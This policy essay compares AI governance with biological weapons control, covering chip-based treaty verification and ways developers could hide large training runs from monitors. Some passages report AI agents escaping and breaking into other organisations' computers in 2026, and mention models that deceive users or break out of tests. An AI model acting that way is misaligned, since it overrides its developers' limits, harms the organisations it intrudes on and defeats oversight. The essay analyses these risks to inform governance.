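*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) goes further and argues that the concept fits only commercial AI, where standards bodies, the EU and company ethics boards overlap and respond to one another. Rival blocs develop strategic and military AI separately, and the paper argues that better institutions could not fix this. That last claim is too strong, since American and Soviet officials built joint institutions for nuclear weapons, which were among the most strategic technologies. But the description of separate development is accurate enough to matter, because the EU's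 inquiries cover companies and don't reveal what AI systems armies are training.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) offers a more hopeful reading, citing Elinor Ostrom's research on water and fisheries to argue that networked, polycentric governance may suit AI better than a single point of control. But the water producers Ostrom studied could measure one another's use. AI developers and their governments mostly can't monitor one another this way, which is the same difficulty biosecurity has.

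AI governance has the beginnings of a web of prevention. A regulator with real powers has started to check what companies tell it, but only in one jurisdiction, and no part of the web checks what governments do.

### Why AI might follow biology

The argument that AI will follow biology starts with dual use. One customer may use a model to find and fix a software flaw, and another may use the same model to exploit it. Models also spread, and nobody can recall one after its developer publishes its weights, the numbers that encode what it learned in training. Most frontier developers are private companies with secrets to protect, like the drug and biotechnology firms whose interests counted against the protocol in 2001. The United States and China are also rivals, and neither wants the other's inspectors in its data centres.

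If these conditions last, governments will probably settle for measures that each can take alone. Those measures could restrain careless companies and small groups, but, as in biology, they would do little to stop a government that wanted to break a promise.

Dual use may cause less trouble in AI than in biology. A visitor to a vaccine plant has to judge what the product is for, whereas inspectors enforcing a treaty limit on the size of training runs would only have to measure how much computing took place, whatever its purpose. Such a limit would work only as long as compute is a fair guide to danger. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist whom Ansari quotes, calls that relationship "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it do more computing each time it answers, which a limit on training would not cover.

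AI's dependence on advanced chips and large data centres is the best reason to expect its governance to take a different path. Ansari reports that in 2023 only TSMC, Samsung and Intel made the most advanced chips, with TSMC dominant. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, and satellites can detect their heat. The $1.6 million germ facility Koblentz describes had no such signature.

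Suppose, in round figures, that a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A site with 100,000 chips would reach the limit in about 29 days, while a hidden site with 1,000 chips would need almost eight years. Keeping a site small enough to hide would therefore slow an AI programme, whereas a biologist can grow a large batch from a small culture.

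But developers keep learning to get the same ability from less computing. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds a year, after two years the hidden site could train a model as capable as the banned one in less than eleven months. The treaty would have to lower its limit regularly, and each reduction would restrict more ordinary research.

Developers might also avoid big sites. Start-ups have already used computers spread across continents to train models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Frontier models are generally much larger, and Ansari notes that it is unclear how far such methods can keep up. A company could also split a training run among several cloud providers. According to a RAND calculation that Ansari cites, a developer could in theory have disguised the training of BLOOM, a 2022 language model, as 58 smaller runs.

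These replies weaken the physical argument but don't defeat it. The most capable models at any given time, which are the ones governments worry about most, will probably still need large sites for a while. Verification could give governments some warning and some time. It would be much less useful against people who want to copy a model from a few years earlier.

### No taboo, less time and rules written by companies

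The web of prevention depends on a ban that almost every government accepts. AI governance looks worse off because it has no similar ban. Companies and governments openly say they intend to build more capable systems, and investors reward them for it. A customs officer who stops a suspicious fermenter is helping to enforce a treaty that the buyer's own government has probably signed, whereas an American officer who stops a shipment of chips is enforcing American policy, which a Chinese buyer has no reason to feel bound by.

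But inspections don't require a taboo. The United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of nuclear weapons and thought themselves entitled to them. They accepted short-notice inspections under START I, their first treaty to cut long-range weapons, because both found its limits useful. Wasil and colleagues describe how inspectors from each country even stayed around the clock at certain sites in the other and checked every vehicle large enough to carry a missile. The arrangement was fragile, though. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the successor treaty six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine.

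Governments could also agree on a narrower ban than one on "dangerous AI". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would prohibit large-scale training but let people keep using existing chatbots. Persuading the leading countries to want such a rule is harder than drafting it.

Speed is another difference. Negotiators spent more than six years on the biological protocol. At AI's current pace, a treaty that took as long would describe technology several generations old by the time anyone signed it. Hashim and colleagues call even SAFE AI's 18-month delay "a very, very long wait".

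Fast change can also bring political shocks sooner. Biological institutions mostly grew after crises, and AI governance seems to be developing the same way. The agents escaped in the summer, the White House accord followed in September and the European requests in October. It is hard to prove that the incidents caused the accord, but on 16 September ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, and many other organisations cited them in a letter asking the Senate for binding standards.

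The same letter said that companies cannot be "allowed to set their own rules". AI companies do write many of their own rules. They draft their own safety policies, and under the accord they will set their own minimum standards and hire their own auditors. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model.

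Here DNA screening is a better comparison than the Convention, because suppliers wrote the first standards and the government later borrowed most of them. That took almost twenty years, and nobody is known to have built a weapon from synthetic DNA in that time. AI companies' agents have already broken into other organisations' computers, so the companies have a weaker case for asking regulators to be patient.

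Governing AI through company rules has one advantage over controlling biological weapons, because a private developer in California is easier to supervise than a secret army laboratory. A court can compel the developer to hand over documents, and its staff can often resign and talk. That advantage disappears if governments take over frontier development.

### Verification through chips

Proposals to verify an AI treaty mostly focus on chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors would check that a country's declared computing did what the country claimed, and look for computing it had not declared. Nuclear inspectors face the same two tasks with uranium.

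Suppose a country declares a data centre with 100,000 chips and says it only answers customers' questions there. Verification might work like this:

1. Inspectors count the chips on arrival and compare their serial numbers with the makers' sales records.
2. Cameras and guards at the gates make sure that nobody removes chips or brings in more. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this as highly feasible within two years and cites the START inspections as a precedent.
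3. Sensors record how much electricity the chips use, and taps on the network record how much data passes between them. Training a large model usually requires chips to exchange far more data than answering questions does.
4. If the readings do not fit the declaration, inspectors ask for an explanation and for records of the work. They might rerun a sample of it to see whether the results match.
5. Meanwhile other officials look for undeclared sites, using satellite images, electricity records, chip sales and tips from staff.

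The draft treaty would add continuous on-site monitoring of chip use. Its drafters compare this with inspection at American slaughterhouses, which may not operate without a government inspector present. The treaty would also allow limits on the speed of connections between chips, so that a site could run models for customers but would struggle to train a large one.

The equipment for the strictest checks does not exist yet. Ansari sorted 20 hardware measures by how close they were to use. Cloud companies could supply billing records today. Software that identifies AI training from power and network readings reached 95 percent accuracy in one study, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who is trying to fool it. A treaty would depend most on chips that count their own operations and mathematical proofs of what a training run involved, and both still need research.

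Designing such chips could take 18 months to four years, and getting enough of them into data centres another four years. Meanwhile, China is working to make its own advanced chips. If it succeeds before the monitoring technology is ready, a few Western and Taiwanese firms will no longer be able to build the monitoring into nearly everyone's hardware, so Ansari thinks the time to act is limited. A government with a good laboratory could defeat the protection on a few chips, but he does not think the hardware has to be tamper-proof. It would be enough if tampering left traces that inspectors could find, much as the IAEA's seals show that somebody has opened a container.

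*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) found many parallels between nuclear inspection and AI verification, including the need to protect secrets and to account for dual-use equipment across a whole country. But it predicted that states would accept less expense and intrusion for AI, because they gave AI security a lower priority. That may be changing, although no government has yet offered to let foreign inspectors into its largest data centres.

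### Would inspectors replace the web?

People who design hardware verification seldom propose it as a replacement for other controls. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to pause dangerous training worldwide that relies on export controls, customer checks and chip registries as well as hardware. It compares this system to taxation, where a tax code sets the rules, employers withhold tax from wages, and auditors later look for cheating. In these terms, AI governance has some rules and some withholding but hardly any auditing.

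The two approaches also detect different problems. Chip monitoring might reveal a secret training run, but it would not show whether a model deceives its users or breaks out of a test. The incidents of summer 2026 happened at known companies that were openly developing AI, where evaluators, safety teams and employees who report problems would be more useful than chip monitoring. But evaluators can test only the models they are given.

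They can still be rivals. AI negotiators could wait for perfect chips and neglect everything else, much as the Convention's parties waited for the protocol in the 1990s. The opposite mistake could also occur, as happened in biology after 2001. A government that dislikes inspections could point to auditors, safety policies and early access to models as a substitute.

The chip controls conflict more directly with a treaty. They are the strongest international measure in force, and they depend on the same concentrated industry that verification would use. But they give China a strong reason to build its own industry. A game-theoretic study that Ansari cites found that very strict controls can speed up a rival's innovation. If so, the United States may be losing the leverage it would need to negotiate inspections. Looser controls, however, would give China more computing power sooner without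 requiring it to promise anything in return.

A bargain might connect the two. Wasil and colleagues note that the nuclear and chemical agencies help their members with peaceful uses of the technology, which gives countries a reason to join. China, for example, could accept monitored chips in return for access to more of them. The biological precedent is discouraging, because exporters and importers have argued for decades over what Article X promises. Negotiators would do well to specify the number of chips, the terms and who decides, instead of promising "the fullest possible exchange".

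### Lessons from the Convention and the Select Agent Program

The first lesson Wasil and colleagues draw from their five case studies is the importance of verification. They expect any international AI agreement to need it, because AI may be too strategically valuable for states to rely on promises. The Convention fits that conclusion well, but the comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because nuclear and chemical inspections may have a better record partly because their materials are easier to track. For AI, the lesson is strongest for very large training runs, where chips can be tracked much as uranium can.

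The authors expect governments to accept more openness about AI as they come to see the risks as greater. Verification would then have to wait for a disaster, or at least a bad scare. Engineers could shorten the wait by building tools that reveal how much computing took place without revealing the model, and governments could fund that research now without a treaty.

IAPS considers the Select Agent Program, which requires laboratories to register before they possess a listed germ, a useful precedent for licensing AI during development. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer would need permission before training a very capable model, or at least before its own staff used it. SAFE AI's evaluators would come close to this. The comparison is imperfect because a laboratory knows what anthrax can do before acquiring it, while a developer has to train and test a model to learn what it can do.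 An AI licence would therefore have to include checks during development.

The programme also shows the danger of relying on lists. A fixed compute threshold is a checklist with one item, with the same attractions and faults as a list of germs. Rules based on risk would fit better, but they require officials who can judge a model for themselves. IAPS counts the government's relative lack of expertise among a regulator's main problems. Vague wording would also draw the kind of complaints that American scientists have made about the 2026 policy on risky research.

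The most troubling lesson is that a weak first agreement can stay weak. The Convention began without inspectors and still has none more than fifty years later. An AI treaty that contained only principles and yearly reports could remain just as limited, because governments could say they had dealt with the problem, and any one of them might block an improvement. Cihon, Maas and Kemp warned in 2020 that locking in an inadequate central institution could be worse than leaving governance fragmented. Hashim makes a similar point about domestic law, fearing that Anthropic's bill would use up a rare political opportunity and forestall stronger rules.

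But weak controls can be strengthened later. The IAEA's inspectors concentrated on declared nuclear sites until the 1991 Gulf War exposed a secret Iraqi programme. The agency's members then agreed on a stronger model agreement, which gave inspectors more information and wider access in the states that adopted it. The agency already had staff, laboratories and experience, and could say what it needed. The Biological Weapons Convention had no such organisation that could learn from its failures, and its members could change course only by consensus.

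A modest AI treaty might therefore be worth having if it set up a technical staff, let members tighten the rules by a large majority vote, and left countries free to do more on their own. A treaty that postponed all three until a later conference would be much more like the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention.
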